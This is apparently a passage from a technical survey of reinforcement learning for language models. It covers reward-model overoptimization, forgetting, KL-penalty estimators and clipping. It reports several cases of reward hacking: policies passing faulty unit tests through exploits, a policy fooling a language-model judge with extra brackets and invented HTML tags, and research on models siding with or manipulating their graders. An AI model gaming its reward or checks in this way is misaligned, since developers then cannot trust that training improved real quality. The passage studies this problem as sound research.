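The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. R is the gain over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

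To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the slope to zero:

α - β log d - β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β - 1) and R(d*) = βd*.

For best-of-n, the same method gives d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, with illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20), where the gain is 0.90. The gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 148.

| KL divergence from the start | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
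|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain with β = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gold gain with β = 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.52 |

Because β is in an exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model moves the peak a long way. With β = 0.15, the peak comes at a divergence of about 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller β, while α hardly changed. A larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one and gained less.

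Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the learned score rather than from drift. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is noise. The score then overstates the improvement, but the true quality still rises with it. Gao and colleagues explain falls in quality by pointing to responses outside the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more has stopped helping.

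New comparisons collected from the current policy should therefore delay the peak. If α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to d, splitting the run into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds βd log k to the gold score. In the example with β = 0.2, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the gain at a divergence of 64 from 0.67 to 1.78. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their curve but did not test it.

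Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result is only weak evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

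The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain for responses whose qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), more divergence cannot raise the upper bound on the gain, because the comparisons contain no further information for selecting responses. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this limit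 on useful divergence from 8.7 to 13.3, and the upper bound on the gain by only 24%.

To test the prediction, they treated a 70-billion-weight reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log M for 99.0%, and √M for only 80%. These fits barely distinguish √log M from log M, but they clearly show that returns diminish steeply. The gain grew just as slowly when noise reversed a third of the labels. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the numerical limit on K doesn't apply to it.

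An automatic checker, such as a unit test, is as accurate on the millionth response as on the first, because it wasn't fitted to a sample of earlier responses. But it checks only part of what the developers want, and training can move the policy toward responses that pass the check and fall short in ways it doesn't measure. For example, in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers to questions about images, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for any response under 20 words to keep the policy from collapsing into degenerate short answers.

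Hard prompts are the most vulnerable to reward hacking because the model rarely solves them properly. Suppose the model properly solves a programming problem in 0.1% of attempts, and in another 1% it passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Ten of every eleven rewarded responses use the exploit, so the updates mostly reinforce it. The developers have to repair the tests, since collecting more human comparisons would not help.

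Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do this. The warning is more relevant now that Højmark and colleagues have found that later versions of o3 side more with their supposed grader, although those experiments did not test whether the model could manipulate a grader.

### How much the model forgets

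Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much supervised training and GRPO cause this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only when it also weakened older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

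Of the measurements they tested, the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task's prompts. In a small image-recognition network, which they could train to completion many times, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

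Their explanation is that policy-gradient training redistributes probability among responses the model already gives, whereas supervised training on written answers can move it to any response. Suppose a model π₀ gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.6. Of the policies π that are always correct, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) drops the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their original proportions, 0.75 to 0.25, for a divergence of log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the written answers are all B, supervised training aims for a policy that always answers B, which is no more accurate but has a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3.

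Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the initial policy π₀. The result is exact if each round refits the policy to its own correct samples. An ordinary gradient step on a softmax behaves differently. If A and B are both correct and A is three times as likely, the step raises A's logit three times as much as B's, which favours A further. The theorem also concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting best. This mismatch matters less because KL(π ‖ π₀) still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small network.

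Two of their experiments support the explanation more directly. In the small network, they calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So supervised training can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, if its targets are close enough to the original model's predictions. On the science task, they compared four objectives to test whether forgetting depended on the source of the samples or on the use of wrong answers. Two methods sampled from the current policy and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that sampled from the current policy caused little forgetting, while both that used fixed data caused more.

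Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles), then tested them on the other two, as well as on mathematics and safety. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-weight model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table shows the percentage-point change on the trained task, then the average change on the others.

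| Trained task | Supervised training | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / -27.8 | +17.8 / -7.7 | +18.4 / -3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / -38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / -36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot little on two of the three tasks, so how GRPO computes advantages can't be the main protection against forgetting. Removing the penalty meant to limit drift also made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

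Another of their comparisons counts against the explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained each model on correct answers it had written before training. By the argument above, these answers are the closest correct target available, so training on them should do little harm to other tasks. Yet Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own general-knowledge answers, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. It also ended up about ten times as far from the original model in KL divergence as it did with GRPO, so a close target does not guarantee that the trained model stays close. One plausible reason is that the model fits the particular wording of a few fixed samples, at most five per question here, rather than the distribution they came from.

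Refreshing the samples solved most of the problem. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training on those answers matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes less compute than sampling for every update, and the result suggests that somewhat old samples still provide the benefit.

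The paper's explanation uses a simulation in which the policy's probability distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another near the new task. Training on samples from the new task stretches the distribution towards them and takes probability from the old peak. Training on the policy's own samples mostly moves the nearby peak towards the new task and leaves the old peak in place. This advantage depends on having the nearby peak. With a single peak, training on the policy's own samples caused slightly more forgetting than training on samples from the new task. Even with two peaks, it began to cause forgetting as the new task moved further away.

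### Where the protection fails

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. They varied whether the student wrote the training text (on-policy) or the teacher did (off-policy), and kept everything else the same. Who wrote the text hardly affected forgetting, but the learning rate had a large effect. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the teacher or the student had written the text.

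This result weakens any claim that training a model on its own text is enough to prevent forgetting, but it does not test reinforcement learning directly. In this set-up, the teacher's probabilities set the target for each next token, even when the student wrote all the preceding text, whereas policy-gradient training reinforces only tokens that the policy itself sampled. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues theoretically that when a model acts as its own teacher, and the teacher prefers different correct answers from the original model, the student drifts further from the original than its success rate requires. The paper assumes, but does not show, that this extra drift leads to extra forgetting.

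The learning rate could also explain some of the earlier results. Chen, Razin and colleagues did try a smaller one for supervised training. It reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Piskorz and colleagues found no such conflict between forgetting less and learning the new task when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's preferred tokens. Those probabilities give the student much more information than a single written answer does.

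The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also weaker than it first appeared. Across the smaller models in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation was 0.52, and a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift differently and found almost the same amount in three trained models that had forgotten very different amounts. The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot the least, but it also learned little, and its score on school mathematics rose only from 44.8% to 47.2%.

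Luo and colleagues offer a reason for the inconsistency: what matters is how far the model has moved on the old tasks, and its movement on the new task may be a poor guide to that. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length, and D the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses. With B = 1 and H = 200, a D of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A D of 0.01 gives a limit of 100 points, which rules nothing out.

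They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent tasks in succession. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when they tested each task right after training on it to 48.5% when they tested all five at the end. With supervised training, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The model therefore lost about half as much accuracy with reinforcement learning, but the loss was still substantial and extended to general benchmarks outside the sequence. Discouraging changes to the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks raised the final average to 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. The choice of weights mattered, since protecting a random set of the same size gave only 56.2%.

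Training a model on its own samples keeps the training text close to what the model now writes, but it creates other shifts. New samples don't update the reward model or reveal losses on tasks outside the run, so developers have to collect new judgements and retest old abilities separately. They have to do both more often the further the policy moves.

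## The KL penalty: what it does, how to compute it and when to leave it out

A learned grader is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so developers often charge the policy for moving away from them. The trainer then maximises

J = E[ R(x, y) ] - β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the frozen reference model and β sets the price of drift. For one response, the charge is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is a sum over tokens. Implementations usually add the grader's score at the end of the response and spread the penalty across the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If each of 1,000 tokens adds 0.01 to the divergence, the total is 10. That takes 0.5 off the average reward at β = 0.05 but only 0.001 at β = 0.0001, and published runs use values as far apart as these.

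### The policy that the penalty aims for

For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty are sums over the same responses, so they combine into one:

J = Σ π R - β Σ π log(π / π_ref) = -β Σ π log( π / (π_ref exp(R/β)) ).

The products π_ref exp(R/β) do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

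J = β log Z - β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then normalised. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that this follows from the objective, whichever algorithm the trainer uses.

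Suppose answer A has reward 1 and probability 0.1 under the reference model, and answer B has reward 0 and probability 0.9. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and B's is 0.9, so A's final probability is about 0.23. It rises to about 0.45 at β = 0.5 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. The two answers are equally likely at β = 1 / ln 9, or about 0.46.

If two responses have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model at any β. An unpenalized gradient step instead favours the more common answer. But the penalty also preserves ratios that the developers would rather change. If the reference model passes a faulty test with an exploit ten times as often as with a proper solution, the exploit remains ten times as common in π* at every β, although a large β can keep both rare.

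With an all-or-nothing reward, a small β hardly limits the success rate. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023, while the average reward rises by 0.9. A β this small mainly affects which correct answers the policy gives most often and how the policy changes during training.

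### Why a penalized policy can still lose its variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often asks for a narrow policy. Taking the ratio of two responses under π* cancels Z:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + (R(y₁) - R(y₂)) / β.

A small difference in reward therefore becomes an enormous difference in probability when β is small. With β = 0.001 and equal reference probabilities, a response that scores 0.1 higher is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of about 10⁴³. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so π* can put nearly all its probability on one of two equally good responses because of noise in their scores. When a checker gives two correct answers the same reward, only the first term affects their relative probability, so the answer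 that was more likely under the reference model stays more likely by the same factor, however small β is.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives a nonzero probability to every action that the reference model could take. The two results don't conflict mathematically, but no run will ever sample a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, even though that probability is nonzero. For a model that learns only from its samples, GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of collapse is therefore more useful.

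Their experiments show more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. When rewards are equal, however, π* keeps the original model's probabilities for the two answers. Unless the original model almost never answered 2, the training process must have eliminated one of the answers, perhaps because later updates amplified chance differences between batches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On that account, the KL penalty only counteracts this tendency and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

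GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that π* spreads over all the good responses. They choose a threshold for "good" and, among the good responses in a batch, take the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor z. Every good response y then gets the reward

R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) - log π_ref(y) ).

For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22. In the formula for π*, that bonus multiplies its probability by nine, which makes the two answers equally likely. With this change, the model learned to give both answers about equally often in many runs on the 1-or-2 task.

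On open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.88 to between 4.14 and 4.62, depending on the form of KL penalty. It also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. By one measure, its answers still varied less in meaning than the original model's. In two drug-design tasks, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose by 4% to 12%, gains comparable to the variation between runs. The method also depends on the threshold, because everything above the threshold is treated as equally good.

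### Estimating the divergence from samples

Trainers estimate the KL divergence, like the gradient of the reward, from the tokens that the policy samples. Let r = π_ref(token) / π(token). Three estimates are in common use, and Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains the reasoning behind them:

k1 = -log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r - 1 - log r.

The average of k1 over samples from π is the KL divergence by definition. But k1 is negative whenever the reference model finds the token more probable than the policy does, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative and is less noisy when the two models are close, but it is slightly biased. k3 adds r - 1 to k1. The average of r is Σ π × (π_ref / π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the added term averages to zero and k3 stays unbiased. k3 is also never negative, because log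 r is at most r - 1.

If a policy gives A a probability of 0.40 and the reference model gives it 0.25, with B as the only other option, the true KL divergence is 0.054. k1 is 0.470 for a sample of A and -0.223 for a sample of B. k3 is 0.095 for A and 0.027 for B, which are much closer together. k1 and k3 both average 0.054 over the policy's samples, while k2 averages 0.059.

A trainer can reduce the noise further by calculating the exact divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, so that only the preceding text is sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses this method.

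### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

A change in the weights affects the average of any estimate k in two ways. It changes the value of k for a given sample, and it changes how often the policy draws that sample. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

Trainers either add the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, or subtract it from the reward. Differentiating it as part of the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because the software can't differentiate through sampling. Subtracting it from the reward as a plain number gives only the second term.

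For k1, the first term is E[∇log π], which is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty. Subtracting it from the reward gives the whole gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though its value is biased. Differentiating k3, whose value is unbiased, gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped.

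The table shows the results for the two-answer policy when the reference probability of A is 0.25. A positive number means the penalty lowers the probability of A, so a correct penalty should be positive in the first column and negative in the second.

| | Policy gives A 0.40 | Policy gives A 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.166 | -0.099 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.166 | -0.099 |
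| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.166 | -0.099 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.150 | -0.150 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.016 | 0.051 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. When A's probability has fallen to 0.10, A is already rarer than under the reference model. But k3 is never negative, so A still gets a penalty of 0.58, against 0.02 for B, and the update makes A rarer still. With k1, the penalty for A would be -0.92, which raises A's reward and makes A more likely again.

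With k3 in the loss, the penalty pulls in the right direction but leads to a different final policy. For the swapped divergence, Tang and Munos give the optimum as β π_ref(y) / (Λ - R(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example, in which A has reward 1 and reference probability 0.1, this gives:

| β | Final probability of A, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Final probability of A, KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
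|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.91 |

The same β can therefore give a looser or tighter constraint, depending on the version. Tang and Munos also show that k3's penalty comes entirely from r - 1, the term added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the estimate unbiased but scales the penalty by λ.

In long responses, it also matters that a penalty in the loss adjusts each token's probability given the text before it but doesn't account for how that token affects the text that follows. An early token may add little divergence itself but lead to a passage where the policy diverges widely from the reference model. Subtracting k1 from the reward accounts for this if each token's return includes the k1 terms of all later tokens as well as its own.

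Old samples bias all these estimates. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the function no longer estimates either KL divergence if the tokens came from another source. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that old samples usually affect k2's gradient less than the others, and proposes combining k3's value with k2's gradient.

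### What the choice does to a real run

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems, using fresh samples for every update and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, best results | Unstable at several values of β |
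| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some values, including 1, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was also unstable at 0.1. This fits the theory that k1 in the loss adds only noise. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to its large bias and variance.

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a further test with Qwen, using k3 in both the reward and the loss restored the full gradient. Training no longer collapsed, and the results were better than with k3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the missing half of the gradient caused the problems, rather than k3 itself.

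The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because the same β doesn't constrain the two policies equally. Performance rose as β fell in both stable versions, so some of the gap may come from a difference in penalty strength. On a separate code-reasoning task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty. These results therefore support computing the penalty correctly when one is used, but they don't support adding one.

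The penalty was more useful when sampling lagged well behind training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (the maximum age of the sampling policy, in updates). With β = 0.005, training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k3 in the reward, with k1 in the loss, and without a penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10. All four versions have biased gradients on old samples, so the benefit there doesn't depend on an unbiased gradient.

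### Why preference training usually keeps it

Preference training relies on a learned grader, so it stands to benefit most from limiting drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen2.5 models with and without a penalty for three kinds of grader, with the strength of each method tuned. The first three rows show how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the rest show accuracy on school mathematics.

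| Grader and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
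| Automatic rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped with every learned grader but did not help with either automatic rule. The most extreme case was the larger model with a language-model judge, where accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw the policy exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

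The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' alternative to the penalty, which discourages large gradients and so steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights hardly change the reward. The idea is that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk of the grader, so its reward is fragile. This method did best in every row, although all the models were small. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an error that is robust.

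Even a correctly computed KL penalty fails in principle for some kinds of reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

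Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward error of t with probability 1/t³. Raising that probability to 1/t adds about 1 to the average reward. This requires a divergence of about 0.08 at t = 100, but only about 0.002 at t = 10,000. Nearly all the other responses stay the same, so the policy is no better than the reference model. If the response's original probability is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.94 at t = 100 and about 1 at t = 10,000, so the divergence does not shrink as errors become more extreme. The closed-form optimum also fails in the first, heavy-tailed case, because Z is infinite for every β.

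The theorem assumes that the reward has no upper limit, and it shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, so true quality could still improve. They are less optimistic about runs that cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, because the policy can then gain the most reward for a given divergence through rare, extreme errors.

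A bounded reward prevents this failure. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.002 can raise it by at most about 0.03. Clipping a learned reward also prevents the failure, but it can change the goal. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

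They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random text. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, far less than the model could gain at the same divergence by favoring the reference model's own better responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

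If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the policy drifted further. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that cause large errors, such as excessive length, also make the response worse. Light tails alone therefore don't guarantee that a KL penalty will prevent over-optimisation.

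### Why many reasoning recipes drop it or move the reference

The main reason for the penalty doesn't apply when a checker compares final answers, because the checker doesn't lose accuracy as the policy drifts. The penalty also hinders training that needs to change the model's behaviour a lot, such as teaching a base model to reason at length. Leaving it out saves the memory and computing time that the reference model needs. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recipes without a penalty, and a Kimi recipe among those that keep it for stability. The penalty might be worth keeping to protect old abilities, but removing it made little difference to forgetting in most of the models Chen, Razin and colleagues tested.

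According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), methods without a KL penalty rely on other things for stability, namely clipping, filtering out prompts that always succeed or always fail, and how they normalise updates.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a very small penalty, with β = 0.0001. It argues that the case for removing the penalty often concerns base models, whereas NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that supervised training had already taught to reason. The team found that the penalty stabilised training and slowed the loss of entropy. At this β the closed-form optimum is almost unconstrained, so any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on individual updates. NVIDIA uses k3 in the loss, where a rare token can have a large effect. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has reduced it to 0.0001,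 the ratio r is 5,000 and β r is 0.5, which is comparable to an ordinary advantage.

Over a long run, the penalty can come to dominate the loss and stop further progress. When validation scores drop or stop rising, NVIDIA replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. The first of its eight successive runs ended with unstable training and falling scores. After a reset, the second continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. This supports replacing the reference model, but clearing the optimiser may have contributed to the recovery, and several later resets coincided with other changes.

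If training reaches the optimum π* before the reference model is reset, the new reference is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β), and the next stage multiplies it by exp(R/β) again. After k stages, the policy is the one that a single stage with a penalty coefficient of β/k would have reached. In the first example, with β = 1, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.23 after one stage, to 0.45 after two and to above 0.999 after ten. With resets, the penalty therefore limits drift only within each stage, because the original model is no longer the fixed reference.

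Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model can still do better than weakening the penalty. On a summarisation task, where a larger reward model supplied the true scores, a model with one billion weights beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference model. No value of β closed the gap. They trained each stage well past the point where the reward levelled off, and during that extra training gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. However, resets made no real difference for one of the four models on this task, and on a general instruction task they did slightly worse than a fixed reference for two models out of three. They also need many more updates. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes using a moving average as the reference, so that it shifts gradually instead of in jumps.

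The reference can even be the policy that sampled the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form of the penalty, with β = 0.04, for GRPO in experiments that train models from scratch, where there is no earlier model to preserve. Without the penalty, the error rate rose during training when the reward came only at the end of an episode. The penalty restricts how far the policy can move while the trainer reuses one batch, which is also the purpose of clipping, but it does not limit the total drift over a run.

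## Clipping and the reuse of old samples

Sampling takes up much of a run, and more hardware does little to shorten it. A language model writes one token at a time, so a batch isn't complete until its longest response is, and extra processors can't make any one response finish sooner, though they allow more responses to be written at once. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, give this as the reason trainers often sample one large batch and split it into several updates. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of a run's 80 GPUs for sampling and 16 for training. Sampling can take even longer for agents. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes software-repair rollouts that can last more than 100 minutes, with over 80 exchanges between the model and its environment.

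Trainers can use this sampling more efficiently in several ways. They can split 8,192 responses into eight parts and make one update from each, so the last update uses responses from a policy seven updates old. They can train on the same responses more than once. They can also sample asynchronously, with some GPUs generating responses while others train, and each update using the responses that have arrived. One version of the model may then start a long response and a later version finish it. *COPC* (2026) reports that its asynchronous method ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

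In every case the policy has changed by the time the trainer uses a sample. Clipping is the usual safeguard.

### Why the update needs nearby samples

For a response of T tokens sampled from an older policy μ, let wₜ be the importance ratio of token t and A the advantage. The exact gradient and the usual token-level gradient are then:

exact: E[ A (w₁ w₂ … w_T) Σ ∇log π(yₜ) ]

token-level: E[ A Σ wₜ ∇log π(yₜ) ]

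Zheng and colleagues call the token-level objective a first-order approximation of the true objective because the two have the same slope when π equals the sampling policy μ, but not when π moves away from μ.

The longer the response, the closer its token ratios must be to 1 for the token-level gradient to approximate the exact gradient. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the exact gradient weights every token by about 2.7, while the token-level gradient weights it by 1.01. If each ratio is 1.0001, the weights are about 1.01 and 1.0001. In real responses, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but a policy change that has little effect over 100 tokens can still matter over 10,000.

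*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) focuses on the part of the missing correction that accounts for the text before the token. Suppose the current policy produces an opening half as often as the old policy did, but continues it the same way. Every later token has a ratio of 1, so the token-level gradient gives it full weight when it should get half.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the argument on fresh samples. Some objectives, including GRPO's, divide each response's loss by its length, so a token in a 100-token answer counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. With this division, the two gradients differ even when all the ratios are 1. Training with it stayed stable but reached lower benchmark scores, as the theory predicts.

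### PPO's clipping, case by case

For a single token with ratio w, PPO maximises

L = min( w A, clip(w, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) A ),

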